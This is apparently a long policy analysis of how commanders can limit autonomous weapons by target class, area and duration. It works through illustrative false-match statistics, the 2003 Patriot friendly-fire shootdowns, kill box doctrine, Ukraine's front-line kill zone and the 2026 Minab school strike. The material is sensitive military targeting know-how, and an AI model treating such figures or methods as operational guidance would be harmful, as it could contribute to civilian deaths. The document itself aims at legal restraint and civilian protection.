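The ICRC names several ways a weapon can fail between the order and the strike. The target profile may not correspond to objects that meet the legal definition, the sensor may measure wrongly, the software may trigger unreliably, and the warhead may miss. Changing the order from "military vehicles" to "tanks" fixes none of these if staff load the same profile as before. A limit on target class therefore has an effect only if somebody has checked which objects trigger the weapon.

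A specific group is more definite than either. The commander might send the munition against six armoured vehicles that staff have found on the north road. People have then chosen the six vehicles, although the munition may still select which of them it hits.

States had to decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous when people choose only the class of target. On 4 September 2026, shortly before the CCW's experts adopted their final report, their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood "specific group of targets", a phrase in the report's working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system (paragraph 25). According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, he said it means a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a formation they have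 identified. If people name only a category or class, and the system works out which objects within it to strike, the weapon still falls under the description.

On that understanding, the munition over the farmland remains autonomous however narrow its class of target, even if the order permits only one model of tank. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), had already provided that a system can still fit the description even if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. The chair's words are not law, and the group called the description a working one. Türkiye, the only delegation to speak after him, did not dispute his reading but noted that the paragraph was descriptive and left future understandings open.

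The weapon must also be able to distinguish a chosen group from similar targets. If the munition recognizes the six vehicles only by their outline and heat, it will strike a seventh vehicle of the same type as readily as one of the six. To limit it to the group, staff have to add information that applies only to those vehicles, such as their position on the road during the next few minutes. Once the column scatters into the woods, that information is useless and the munition is again searching for any vehicle of that type. In practice, a limit to a specific group is also a tight limit on place and time.

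### How often a match is right

Even an excellent profile can produce mostly wrong matches if real targets are rare among the objects the weapon examines. Statisticians call the proportion of real targets the base rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a munition examines two enemy armoured vehicles and 100 civilian vehicles in the box, and that it detects 90% of such targets and wrongly matches 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000. Over many such missions, it would average 1.8 correct matches and 0.1 false matches per mission, so 1.8 of every 1.9 matches would be right.

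| Civilian vehicles examined | Real targets matched | False matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |

The share of matches that are right is *dT* / (*dT* + *fC*), where *T* is the number of real targets, *d* the share of them that the weapon detects, *C* the number of civilian vehicles and *f* the share of those that it wrongly matches. The class and the profile are the same in every row of the table, and only *C* changes. *C* depends largely on the area and the hours the commander allows, so a limit on the class alone does little to ensure that matches are right.

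The averages assume that the munition can go on searching after each match, but a munition with one warhead strikes whatever it matches first. If it meets the vehicles in random order, the chance that its first match is a real target is slightly higher than the share in the table, but still only about 16% among 10,000 civilian vehicles. Even in the first row, about one mission in ten would produce a false match. If the two armoured vehicles have left the box, every match is false.

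Among 10,000 civilian vehicles, detecting both real targets every time would raise the share of matches that are correct only from 15% to 17%. To reach 95%, the false-match rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000. Staff can lower that rate by requiring a closer match, but the munition will then miss more real targets. If a stricter setting cut false matches to 1 in 10,000 and detection to 45%, about 47% of matches would be correct, and the munition would find half as many of the enemy's vehicles.

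The commander must also ask how the false-match rate was measured. If engineers drive 3,000 civilian vehicles past the sensor without a false match, they can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 vehicles. The rate also depends on the mix of vehicles in the test. If one type of tracked excavator always matches the profile for a tank, and 1 in 1,000 test vehicles was of that type, the measured rate is correct for the test but far too low beside a quarry that has twenty of them.

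The draft report before the CCW's experts in August 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC urged states to keep those words. The final version contains none of them, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In den Bosch told a later meeting that the agreed text still requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A commander could hardly claim to understand a munition's effects without some estimate of its false matches, but a state could dispute that the wording requires such an estimate.

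### The aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot ground-based missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. The batteries were there to intercept ballistic missiles, but crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Both kinds of missile are military by nature, so the choice of target classes was sound.

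A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, when one battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query known as IFF ("identification friend or foe") and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry's findings.

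Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they "should have been much tauter" and should have reflected the threat that Iraq posed. Two failures on the allied side also helped to make the Tornado look hostile. Its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the crew could not see, and nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. A profile for the farmland munition would have the same weakness if it treated a missing signal as a sign of an enemy.

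The board named other contributory factors. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, trust the system and recognize generic threats, but not to recognize false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The summary therefore calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that it was working on its own. The battery was not an autonomous weapon system, since the crew decided to launch. The case is evidence about overly broad profiles, and about how little a human check may add when the person has a minute to decide and only the machine's label to go on.

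US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators blamed the misidentification on the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The accounts are compatible. If a crew can kill two allies while following its rules, much of the responsibility lies with the people who wrote the rules and the classification criteria in advance. Anyone who loads a target profile before a launch is in the same position.

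The other aircraft was an American fighter, as Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, indicates that the system took one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. According to the public summary of its report, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen somewhere. On these figures, two of the eleven objects that Patriot crews fired at were allied aircraft, even though the system shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties, a rate that would look excellent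 in a test.

Skills were a factor too. Officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills needed to track other aircraft had weakened, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the IFF system, better awareness of the surrounding airspace and safe return corridors for aircraft. If allied aircraft kept to such corridors, Patriot crews would have fewer reasons to suspect them, even if nobody improved the profile.

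### Objections to a narrow class

An enemy who learns that only armoured vehicles trigger the munitions can move soldiers in buses and farm lorries instead. A narrow class would then protect forces that hide among civilians while exposing those that use marked military vehicles. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia told the review conference's preparatory committee in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions on these weapons and that states should decide for themselves how to control them.

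The main reply is that the restriction applies only to autonomous weapons. The commander may still attack a bus full of soldiers with a weapon whose operator has identified that bus and checked who is aboard. Widening the class would also make the profile less accurate. If staff added troop-carrying lorries and 1 civilian vehicle in 10 then fitted the profile, again an invented figure, 100 civilian vehicles would produce ten false matches, and about 15% of all matches would be right. That is as bad as the narrow profile among 10,000 civilian vehicles. The main reply is weaker when the enemy is jamming the link to remotely controlled weapons, because the commander may then have no lawful way to stop the bus. Restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature therefore means accepting that some enemy soldiers will get through.

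Decoys are a problem for any target profile. An enemy can build a dummy tank with a heater inside. In an empty field, the dummy wastes one of the attacker's munitions and harms nobody, but beside an occupied house, a strike on it could kill the family and bring no military advantage. Human gunners fall for decoys too, but they can look again when something seems odd. The ICRC expects users to understand how a weapon reacts to deception and countermeasures before they activate it, and it argues that hacking, spoofing and similar interference make these weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime. A false-match rate from a test range, where nobody was trying to fool the sensor, is therefore probably too low. Staff can make decoys harder to build by requiring shape, heat and movement to match together, but the weapon will then miss real tanks that are parked with cold engines.

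Captured and abandoned tanks may no longer be lawful targets, but they still fit the profile, and so does an old tank on a plinth in a village square. Staff can find the memorial on a map and exclude the square. Captured tanks are more dangerous, because the munition could kill the friendly soldiers driving them away, and the commander may not hear of a capture for an hour. Excluding ground that friendly troops are about to enter reduces this risk, as does a short period of operation, but neither protects a farmer towing an abandoned tank off a field. Such cases are rarer than changes in how people use a bus or a lorry, so they do not alter the ranking of the classes, but the commander cannot assume that a tank is a lawful target just because tanks are "military by nature".

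Surrender is the hardest case. IHL forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are defenceless because of wounds, but a crew that has surrendered may still be sitting in a vehicle that fits the target profile, and the munition cannot recognize their intent. States also disagree about what a white flag means. The ICRC cites Canada, Côte d'Ivoire and the United States among those that take it as a wish to negotiate, and Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic among those that take it as surrender.

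A crew that wants to surrender can climb out and walk away, since the profile describes vehicles, and a gunner firing from several kilometres away may not see a white flag either. But the crew may not know that a munition is overhead or what would make it ignore them. A profile that matches only moving vehicles would spare crews who have stopped to surrender, but it would also spare every tank waiting in ambush. The most reliable safeguard is an operator who watches and can call off the strike, but the commander cannot count on this when the enemy is jamming the link. This is one reason to keep the authorized period short even when the class of target is narrow.

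### Targeting people

The ICRC has sought a ban on autonomous weapons that target people since 2021. The wording it proposed in August 2026 would cover any autonomous weapon that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers, or whose target profile represents a person. Its reasoning resembles the argument about the bus, except that a person's status can change within seconds and often depends on intent. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the act lasts. Both would look the same to a sensor. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may also produce much the same signals as one about to shoulder it. The ICRC adds that large numbers of such weapons could kill soldiers who are already wounded or surrendering until nobody is left, which may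 amount to the forbidden practice of giving no quarter. It also fears that police forces would use the weapons and that armed groups would acquire them. The ICRC does not claim that every use would be unlawful, only that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which the risk of violations would not be significant. Using the weapons only against an isolated trench with no civilians for miles would remove the danger to civilians, but not to soldiers in the trench who are wounded or trying to surrender.

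## Setting the area of operation

A munition authorized to strike only armoured vehicles will still fly over tractors, vans and buses, and occasionally one of them will fit the target profile. An area limit restricts how many of them the munition can encounter. It also confines the munition to ground that the commander's staff have studied. Staff may know little about a small area and a great deal about a large one, so the commander cannot choose an area limit by size alone.

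### How many vehicles the munition meets

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the munition's sensors cover a strip 2 kilometres wide and that it flies at 100 kilometres an hour. It then sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. If the farmland has 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, the munition would encounter 100 of them in an hour, and 200 in two hours if there were no area limit.

The commander's box covers only 50 square kilometres, so the munition sweeps it in 15 minutes and passes over 25 civilian vehicles. It then repeats the sweep, and if no vehicle entered or left, it would pass over the same 25 vehicles eight times in two hours. The added risk from repeated passes depends on what causes the errors. If a tractor fits the profile because of its shape, it will trigger a strike on the first pass, and later passes add no risk for the other vehicles. If errors come from temporary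 conditions, such as a shadow or an engine that has just warmed up, every pass is a new chance of a false match. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one false match in two hours is about 2.5% in the first case and 18% in the second. Engineers cannot determine which case they face from a test in which each vehicle passes the sensor only once.

In practice, vehicles do enter the box. Suppose 40 arrive every hour, 30 of them on a main road just inside the northern edge. Over two hours the munition could encounter up to 25 + 80 = 105 different vehicles, counting the 25 already in the box and the 80 that arrive. The general formula is *DA* + *RT*, where *D* is the density of civilian vehicles, *A* the area, *R* the number of arrivals per hour and *T* the time in hours. This is a maximum because some vehicles will cross the box between two of the munition's passes.

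| Box | Area (km²) | Vehicles there at the start | Arrivals in two hours | Most the munition can meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first drawn | 50 | 25 | 80 | 105 |
| Southern half removed | 25 | 12.5 | up to 80 | about 93 |
| Northern strip with the road removed | 45 | 22.5 | 20 | about 43 |

Once the munition has swept the box, the number of vehicles it encounters depends more on new arrivals than on the size of the box. Halving the box makes little difference if the road stays inside it, but moving the northern edge 500 metres south, which excludes the road, removes a tenth of the area and more than half of the vehicles. The munition then cannot attack enemy armour on the road either.

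A box larger than the area the munition can sweep does not limit these encounters. In two hours the munition can sweep 400 square kilometres, so it would meet the same number of vehicles in a box of 500 square kilometres as in one of 1,000. The larger box would still be harder to justify, because staff would have twice as much ground to study.

### Ground that the commander knows

A commander can know a large area far better than a small one. For example, most residents of a one-square-kilometre village near the front may have fled a month ago and some may have returned, while nobody on the commander's staff has seen recent pictures of it. A munition could sweep the village in under a minute, but staff could not say who lives in which house or whose car stands in which yard. In 10,000 square kilometres of open sea with ten merchant ships, all reporting their positions, staff could follow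 every ship on one screen. The same munition would meet an average of 0.4 ships there in two hours. The commander would know the sea area less well if fishing boats that do not report their positions also used it.

The ICRC holds that changes which undermine a commander's judgment become more likely, and larger, as the area grows, the operation lasts longer and events move faster. It considers the risk greatest near cities and other populated places. Because size is only one of the three factors, a slow pace of events, as on a calm sea, can offset a large area. Reducing the area around a village does little to help staff who cannot find out more about it, because the village is still inside the smaller area.

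### Ways to draw the boundary

When the area of operation is a fixed perimeter, such as a box drawn over farmland, staff can check it thoroughly before launch because the fields, houses and roads stay where they are, although traffic moves. The main weakness of a fixed perimeter is that the enemy can drive out of it.

A corridor follows a road, river or railway, and suits a commander who expects an enemy column to use that route. A corridor 20 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide covers only 20 square kilometres, but if the road carries five civilian vehicles per kilometre, the munition encounters 100 in a single pass, four times as many as in one sweep of the whole farmland box.

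The area can also move with whatever the weapon protects. A ship's missile defence, for example, measures distance from the ship and needs no map. Suppose the weapon may strike anything that fits its profile within 10 kilometres of a ship sailing at 30 kilometres an hour. The permitted area is about 314 square kilometres at any moment, but over two hours it sweeps across roughly 1,500. Staff have to know what is in that whole area, which is easier on the high seas than along a coast full of small boats.

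The fourth method is to permit a zone and list the places inside it that the weapon may not strike. Armed forces already do this with conventional weapons. *JP 3-09*, the US joint doctrine on fire support, describes "no-fire areas", which a unit of any size may set up by map grid or by a radius around a point. The ban covers the effects of weapons as well as the weapons themselves, so a shell that lands outside the area but throws fragments into it breaks the rule. Staff should apply the same principle to the munition. If a safe distance from a farmyard is 500 metres, each farmyard takes about 0.8 square kilometres out of the box, and 20 farmyards whose excluded areas do not overlap would take out nearly a third.

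A no-fire area has two exceptions. The headquarters that set it up can approve a particular strike, and a force under attack from inside the area can respond with the minimum force it needs. Both depend on a person's decision at the time, so neither should apply to a munition that strikes without such a decision.

An exclusion list protects only the places on it. If a camp of displaced people forms in a field overnight, the munition may strike there unless staff notice the camp and add it to the list. Staff can instead permit strikes only in areas they have checked. A new camp would then usually lie outside the permitted areas, but the commander would also be unable to strike some places where a strike would have been lawful. Permitting only checked areas is probably better over farmland that few people have surveyed.

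### The military kill box

The closest existing practice to the commander's box is the kill box, an area in which aircraft may attack ground targets without asking the commander who set it up to approve each attack. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to grids that planners drew in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s. *Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) reports that during the 1991 Gulf War, US aircraft used map squares about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometres) on a side to hunt Iraqi ground forces well beyond US troops. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners divided each square into nine smaller ones of 10 by 10 nautical miles. Each smaller square covers about 340 square kilometres, nearly seven times the area of the farmland box.

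Planners in that campaign also called every map square a kill box, whether or not aircraft had permission to attack there, so controllers could send an aircraft to a "kill box" merely to refuel. Officers who reviewed the campaign recommended using the term only for areas where aircraft were to attack, and the first common manual, in 2005, separated the kill box from the map grid. A kill box's boundaries normally follow a reference grid, but they can also follow terrain, coordinates or a radius from a point. The manual distinguished "blue" boxes, open to attack from the air, from "purple" ones, in which both aircraft and artillery may fire, with aircraft usually keeping to set altitudes.

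Under *JP 3-09*, a kill box is three-dimensional, because it has to keep aircraft out of the path of friendly shells. Commanders set it up and adjust it in consultation with the other commanders it affects, and they publish its type, start time and duration. Restrictions keep uninvolved troops and aircraft out. The current manual, the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* (2022), has restricted distribution, so outsiders can compare proposals for autonomous weapons only with these general rules.

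Kill boxes show that armed forces can draw, time and publish such boundaries, but not that a boundary of the same size would be lawful for an autonomous weapon. Aircrew in a kill box do not have to coordinate each attack with their own side, but they must still apply the law to each target. *JP 3-09* states that designating one "is not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". A pilot over 340 square kilometres can look at a lorry and decide to leave it alone, which an autonomous munition cannot do.

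Kill boxes also show how easily a boundary can exist only on paper. The 2005 manual was based on the assumption that the forces' planning software would adopt the new kill box. It did not, because the air force had stopped upgrading the program that produced its daily airspace orders, and the program had no code for a kill box. According to Fillman and DeFore, nobody noticed until a review in 2020. By then, the manuals of 2014 and 2018 had given units instructions they could not carry out in their digital systems. A test in 2021 produced a workable format, but staff still had to track by hand whether each box was open. Fillman and DeFore conclude that a kill box should appear on the official airspace order, since otherwise some units will not know that it exists. The equivalent test for an autonomous munition is to read the boundary back from the munition before launch and check that every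 excluded area, such as a farmyard, is marked.

### How a boundary fails

A boundary on a map restrains a munition only if its computer has the right position. Many drones get their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. Without those signals, a munition can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows over time. If it grew by one kilometre an hour, to use an invented figure, the munition could strike up to 2 kilometres outside the box after two hours. That would enlarge the ground at risk from 50 to about 123 square kilometres. To keep every strike inside the original lines, staff would have to move each edge of the box 2 kilometres inward, which would leave 6 square kilometres.

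False signals, known as spoofing, are worse than jamming because the munition may fly over the wrong valley without detecting an error. The ICRC points out that satellite-guided bombs raise the same problem, since their users must understand the guidance to judge whether an attack is lawful when the enemy is spoofing it. Engineers can reduce the risk by comparing camera images with known landmarks and by removing the munition's permission to strike when its position becomes too uncertain. Staff can help by drawing the boundary along a river or ridge. US doctrine already prefers recognizable terrain for several kinds of boundary, partly so that aircrew can identify it from the air.

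Old maps cause a different failure, in which the munition stays within its boundary but the boundary is wrong. If a clinic has moved since the map's last revision, the exclusion circle protects an empty building and leaves the patients unprotected. Recent pictures help, but they may not show what a building is for. One office may also fail to pass information to another. *JP 3-09* requires staff to turn their lists of protected places into boundaries for every fire plan, and warns that failure to do so may kill or injure civilians.

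Weapons and debris can also land outside the boundary. A vehicle driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 330 metres during a 20-second dive, so the rule has to govern where the munition strikes, not where it first detects the target. A munition that loses power is harder to contain. If it can glide 10 metres forward for every metre it falls, then from a height of one kilometre it could land 10 kilometres away, farther than the box is wide, leaving a live warhead on ground that nobody had assessed. The ICRC wants weapons that nobody can monitor to destroy or disable themselves, and cites a 1907 agreement among states that contact mines at sea must become harmless once their users lose control of them. Self-destruction in the air still drops debris, so it should happen over empty fields where possible.

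Finally, civilians may return to an evacuated area, and some never leave. Owners come back to feed animals or collect documents, and an evacuation order does not physically keep them out. The CCW's 1996 rules on mines call for fencing, monitoring and other protective measures for this reason. Staff can put guards on the roads into a zone behind their own lines, but they can rarely do so on the enemy's side, where the munition searches.

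### The front-line zone in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use "kill zone" to mean the area on both sides of the front where drones make movement dangerous. Unlike a kill box, it has no boundaries or hours set by a commander. In May 2026, Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, used the regularity and density of strikes to estimate its depth at 25 kilometres or more on each side, depending on the section of the front (Levytska, 2026, *Kill zone on both sides of front line reaches 25 km*). A soldier quoted in LRT's *Inside Ukraine's kill zone* instead defined the zone by how far drones can reach.

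Euromaidan Press' *Storm a treeline?* quotes an officer who put the depth of the kill zone in 2023–24 at 3 to 5 kilometres. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s eastern kill zone is 25 km deep*, the commander of a Ukrainian airborne corps expects it to reach 30 kilometres by the end of 2026. These are Ukrainian officers' estimates, not independent measurements, but the officers agree that the zone has grown several times over. At 25 kilometres on each side, every 100 kilometres of front has 5,000 square kilometres of kill zone, a hundred times the area of the farmland box. A rule that let autonomous weapons operate "in the front-line zone" would therefore have allowed them over a much larger area as drones improved, without any change to the rule.

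There are also civilians in the zone. Levytska reported that Ukrainian soldiers had used a ground robot to bring four civilians, one of them injured, out of the contested strip near Lyman. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, collected cases from August to December 2025 in which Russian first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by live video, hit civilian targets in Ukraine. Its regional counts add up to 117, and most of the targets were vehicles on roads, including cars, buses and bicycles. The institute took the cases from Ukrainian officials and describes them as a sample.

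The figures show that civilians still drive in the zone, but people steered these drones, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often an autonomous weapon would hit a civilian car. The institute also documents how some units justify striking civilians who drive there. One Russian drone group warned residents around Kherson that "any vehicle" in the area was a legitimate target, and commentators who support the war make the same claim about all movement in what they call the "red zone". The institute notes that these claims are inconsistent with the law. It considers the strikes deliberate, and a UN commission of inquiry found that Russia's short-range drone attacks were part of a coordinated policy.

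The same error can enter an autonomous weapon's settings without any intent to harm civilians. If staff believe that everyone has left, they may accept a looser target profile, since any vehicle still moving seems likely to be military. Ground robots, for example, carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to a minister quoted in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), and their tasks range from carrying supplies to evacuating the wounded. A munition searching the zone for such robots could not distinguish by outline between one carrying ammunition and one carrying an injured woman. An area limit sets where the weapon may search, but striking a particular class of object there needs its own justification.

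### Mobile warfare and the open sea

Fixed boxes may suit the defence of a base or a static front, but not a fast advance. Enemy armour can cross ten kilometres of farmland in a quarter of an hour, and the commander's own tanks may enter the box before its two hours are over. An enemy who works out where the edges are can also shelter beyond them. The US Marine Corps has faced this problem with conventional weapons. If commanders place the line that governs air attacks too far forward, the enemy can shelter beyond the range of marine artillery, in an area where aircraft cannot attack freely. The marines therefore added a second line of their own, the "battlefield coordination line" (*JP 3-09*).

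But armed forces already move their boundaries to keep up with a battle. US commanders can distribute a series of lines in advance and switch from one to the next on order, and they can set the size and rules of restricted areas before they are needed. Fillman and DeFore report that in past large campaigns US commanders updated the airspace order up to 12 times a day. The commander over the farmland could likewise have staff review five boxes along the expected line of advance and assign each new munition to the one that fits. A munition already in the air keeps its old box unless it receives the change by radio, which the enemy may be jamming.

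At sea, a commander can define the area relative to something else, such as the water within 10 kilometres of a warship but at least 20 kilometres from any shipping lane. This kind of rule can allow a huge area and still be strict, because it fixes the minimum distance from civilians.

Relative areas work less well on land. An area that moves with a tank column limits how far the weapon searches from the column, but it also takes the weapon into villages that nobody has studied. Combining the moving boundary with a fixed one addresses this, so that the weapon may strike within five kilometres of the column, but only on stretches of the route that staff have checked. If 15 kilometres of a 60-kilometre route run through villages, the column needs other protection there.

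## Setting the duration and judging how fast the authorization goes stale

Staff can check the boundaries of the authorized area before launch, and its fields and roads will still be there two hours later, but the people and vehicles may not be. An authorization becomes stale when the facts behind it have changed so much that the commander might no longer give it. How soon that happens depends on the fastest-changing fact without which the commander would have refused. The enemy may use the same model of tank for 20 years, but if the commander agreed to the launch only because the north road was empty, the authorization lasts only as long as the road stays empty.

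### Which facts change fastest

An authorization to attack a fixed military radar is among the slowest to go stale. The ICRC counts radars, tanks and warships among the objects whose contribution to military action varies least, and a fixed radar also stays in one place. The enemy can dismantle it, but that usually takes long enough for satellite pictures to show it. A tank's status is less certain because its crew can abandon it in a minute or the other side can capture it, although on most days neither happens to any given tank.

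A vehicle's use changes faster. A requisitioned civilian lorry keeps its military status only while it carries soldiers, which may be for an afternoon or a single trip. How quickly civilians come and go near a target depends heavily on the place. On a village street, someone may walk out of a house every few minutes. At sea, staff can sometimes rule out a change for a time, because a merchant ship 60 kilometres away sailing at 30 kilometres an hour cannot arrive for two hours.

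Surrender is the most sudden change, and no picture taken before launch is recent enough to rule it out. But it can be rare. A tank crew waiting in a wood far from any fighting may go for months without considering surrender, then give up within a minute of seeing a nearby tank explode. For such crews, the commander needs to know how often surrenders happen in the circumstances the weapon will create.

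Ceasefires are rare, but one can undermine every authorization in force at once. Allied and German delegates signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 soon after five in the morning, and it took effect at eleven. A modern munition activated at ten that morning with a two-hour limit could have kept attacking for an hour after the fighting stopped, because tanks would still have matched its target profile and its sensors could not have detected the agreement.

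Staff can easily overlook weather and the course of the battle when judging how fast an authorization goes stale. The ICRC expects users to know how darkness and weather affect a weapon's sensors. A false-match rate that engineers measured in clear air is no guide to how the weapon will perform in fog. The course of the battle can also make a target less important, as when a tank is guarding a bridge and the bridge falls.

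### When the clock starts

Under a two-hour limit, the commander's munition could strike on information two and a half hours old, because the drone took its pictures at 05:30 and the limit runs from 06:00. The age of the information at the strike is the sum of the delay before intelligence reaches a decision-maker, the time for approval, the munition's flight to the box and the time it spends searching. Suppose analysts needed 10 minutes to study the pictures and the commander took another 20 to approve the launch. The box was 25 kilometres away, a 15-minute flight at 100 kilometres an hour, and the munition searched for 65 minutes before it struck at 07:20. The pictures were then 110 minutes old, and 45 minutes had passed before the search began.

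A shorter search cannot make up for slow intelligence. If staff can rely on a necessary fact for only 31 minutes, the authorization goes stale before the munition reaches the box, so even a one-minute search is too late. In that case the commander needs newer intelligence, collected just before launch or on arrival, or a target for which that fact does not matter.

Devitt observes that a person's control over a projectile depends partly on the time between the decision and its consequences. For an advance authorization, measuring from the decision starts too late, because the decision may depend on old facts. Devitt also draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that people know something only if they would stop believing it once it was no longer true. By that standard, the commander's knowledge that the north road is empty ends at 05:30. At 07:20 the commander still believes it, and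 would believe it just as firmly if a family had stopped there with a flat tyre.

The facts behind the authorization also differ in age. When the munition strikes, the pictures of the road may be 110 minutes old, the map three years old and the tests of the target profile two years old. The duty to keep information up to date until launch covers the map and the tests as well as the pictures. The ICRC adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions by themselves.

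### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. People chose the target, so the strike was not autonomous, but it shows what can happen when nobody measures the age of information from the right point.

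The Iranian school hit by a US strike stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite pictures from 2013 showed the two as one site, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that an American analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main target database. The people who prepared the strike about seven years later worked from a record that did not include those changes. The time limit on an authorization therefore has to run from the last observation that reached the people who decide.

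*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) recounts a July CNN report that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous sites first and left those of fixed sites largely unverified. The Pentagon's targeting system displayed warnings that some records needed checking, but commanders set the warnings aside to move quickly. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven, a software system that combines intelligence from many sources, to spot old or conflicting data. There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or picked the school that was struck, but software cannot detect a change that nobody has entered into its data.

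The evidence that old data contributed to the school strike is strong, although the US government has not published a finding. In March, two sources told Reuters that staff appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence (The Straits Times, *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*). Middle East Eye relayed a New York Times report that US Central Command had derived the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on artificial intelligence as contributing causes. These accounts rely heavily on unnamed people familiar with the same internal inquiry, so they corroborate each other less than independent reports would. As of October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until at least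 after the November elections.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that US forces had not updated their intelligence or confirmed that the building was still a military objective, and that this went beyond negligence, according to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*. The mission also found that the school was the intended point of impact, as Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported, which rules out a stray missile. The US State Department rejected the report.

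According to the mission, another reason for the strike was intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which the United States did not verify sufficiently. Press accounts of the internal inquiry do not emphasize this reason. A commander can leave a building in minutes, while the building's use may not change for decades. If both accounts are right, the attackers relied on intelligence about the commander that they had not confirmed and on information about the building's use that they had not rechecked for years.

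*U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that the mission classed this strike, and one on a sports complex in Lamerd the same day, as "indiscriminate attacks". Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. On either reading, the age of the information affects whether the decision was lawful.

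### A simple model of decay

If a fact changes at a constant average rate *r*, the chance that it has held without a break for a time *t* is e^(−*rt*). If the commander tolerates a chance *q* that the fact has changed, the longest acceptable time since it was last confirmed is −ln(1 − *q*) / *r*, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *q* at 5%, this is about one-twentieth of the average time between changes. A fact that changes on average every 10 hours allows about 31 minutes, and one that changes every 100 days allows about 5 days.

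The average times in this table are invented. They follow the order of the facts described above.

| Fact | Average time between changes | Longest age if *q* is 5% | Longest age if *q* is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed radar is still in service | 100 days | 5 days | 1 day |
| A tank is still in enemy hands and in use | 10 days | 12 hours | 2.4 hours |
| A requisitioned lorry is still in military use | 10 hours | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
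| No civilians are beside a village road | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| A crew under fire has not surrendered | 10 minutes | 31 seconds | 6 seconds |

The formula also gives the highest rate of change that a set duration allows. When the farmland authorization ends at 08:00, the pictures from 05:30 are 150 minutes old. The chance that the facts in them have changed stays within 5% only if those facts change, on average, no more than about once every 49 hours.

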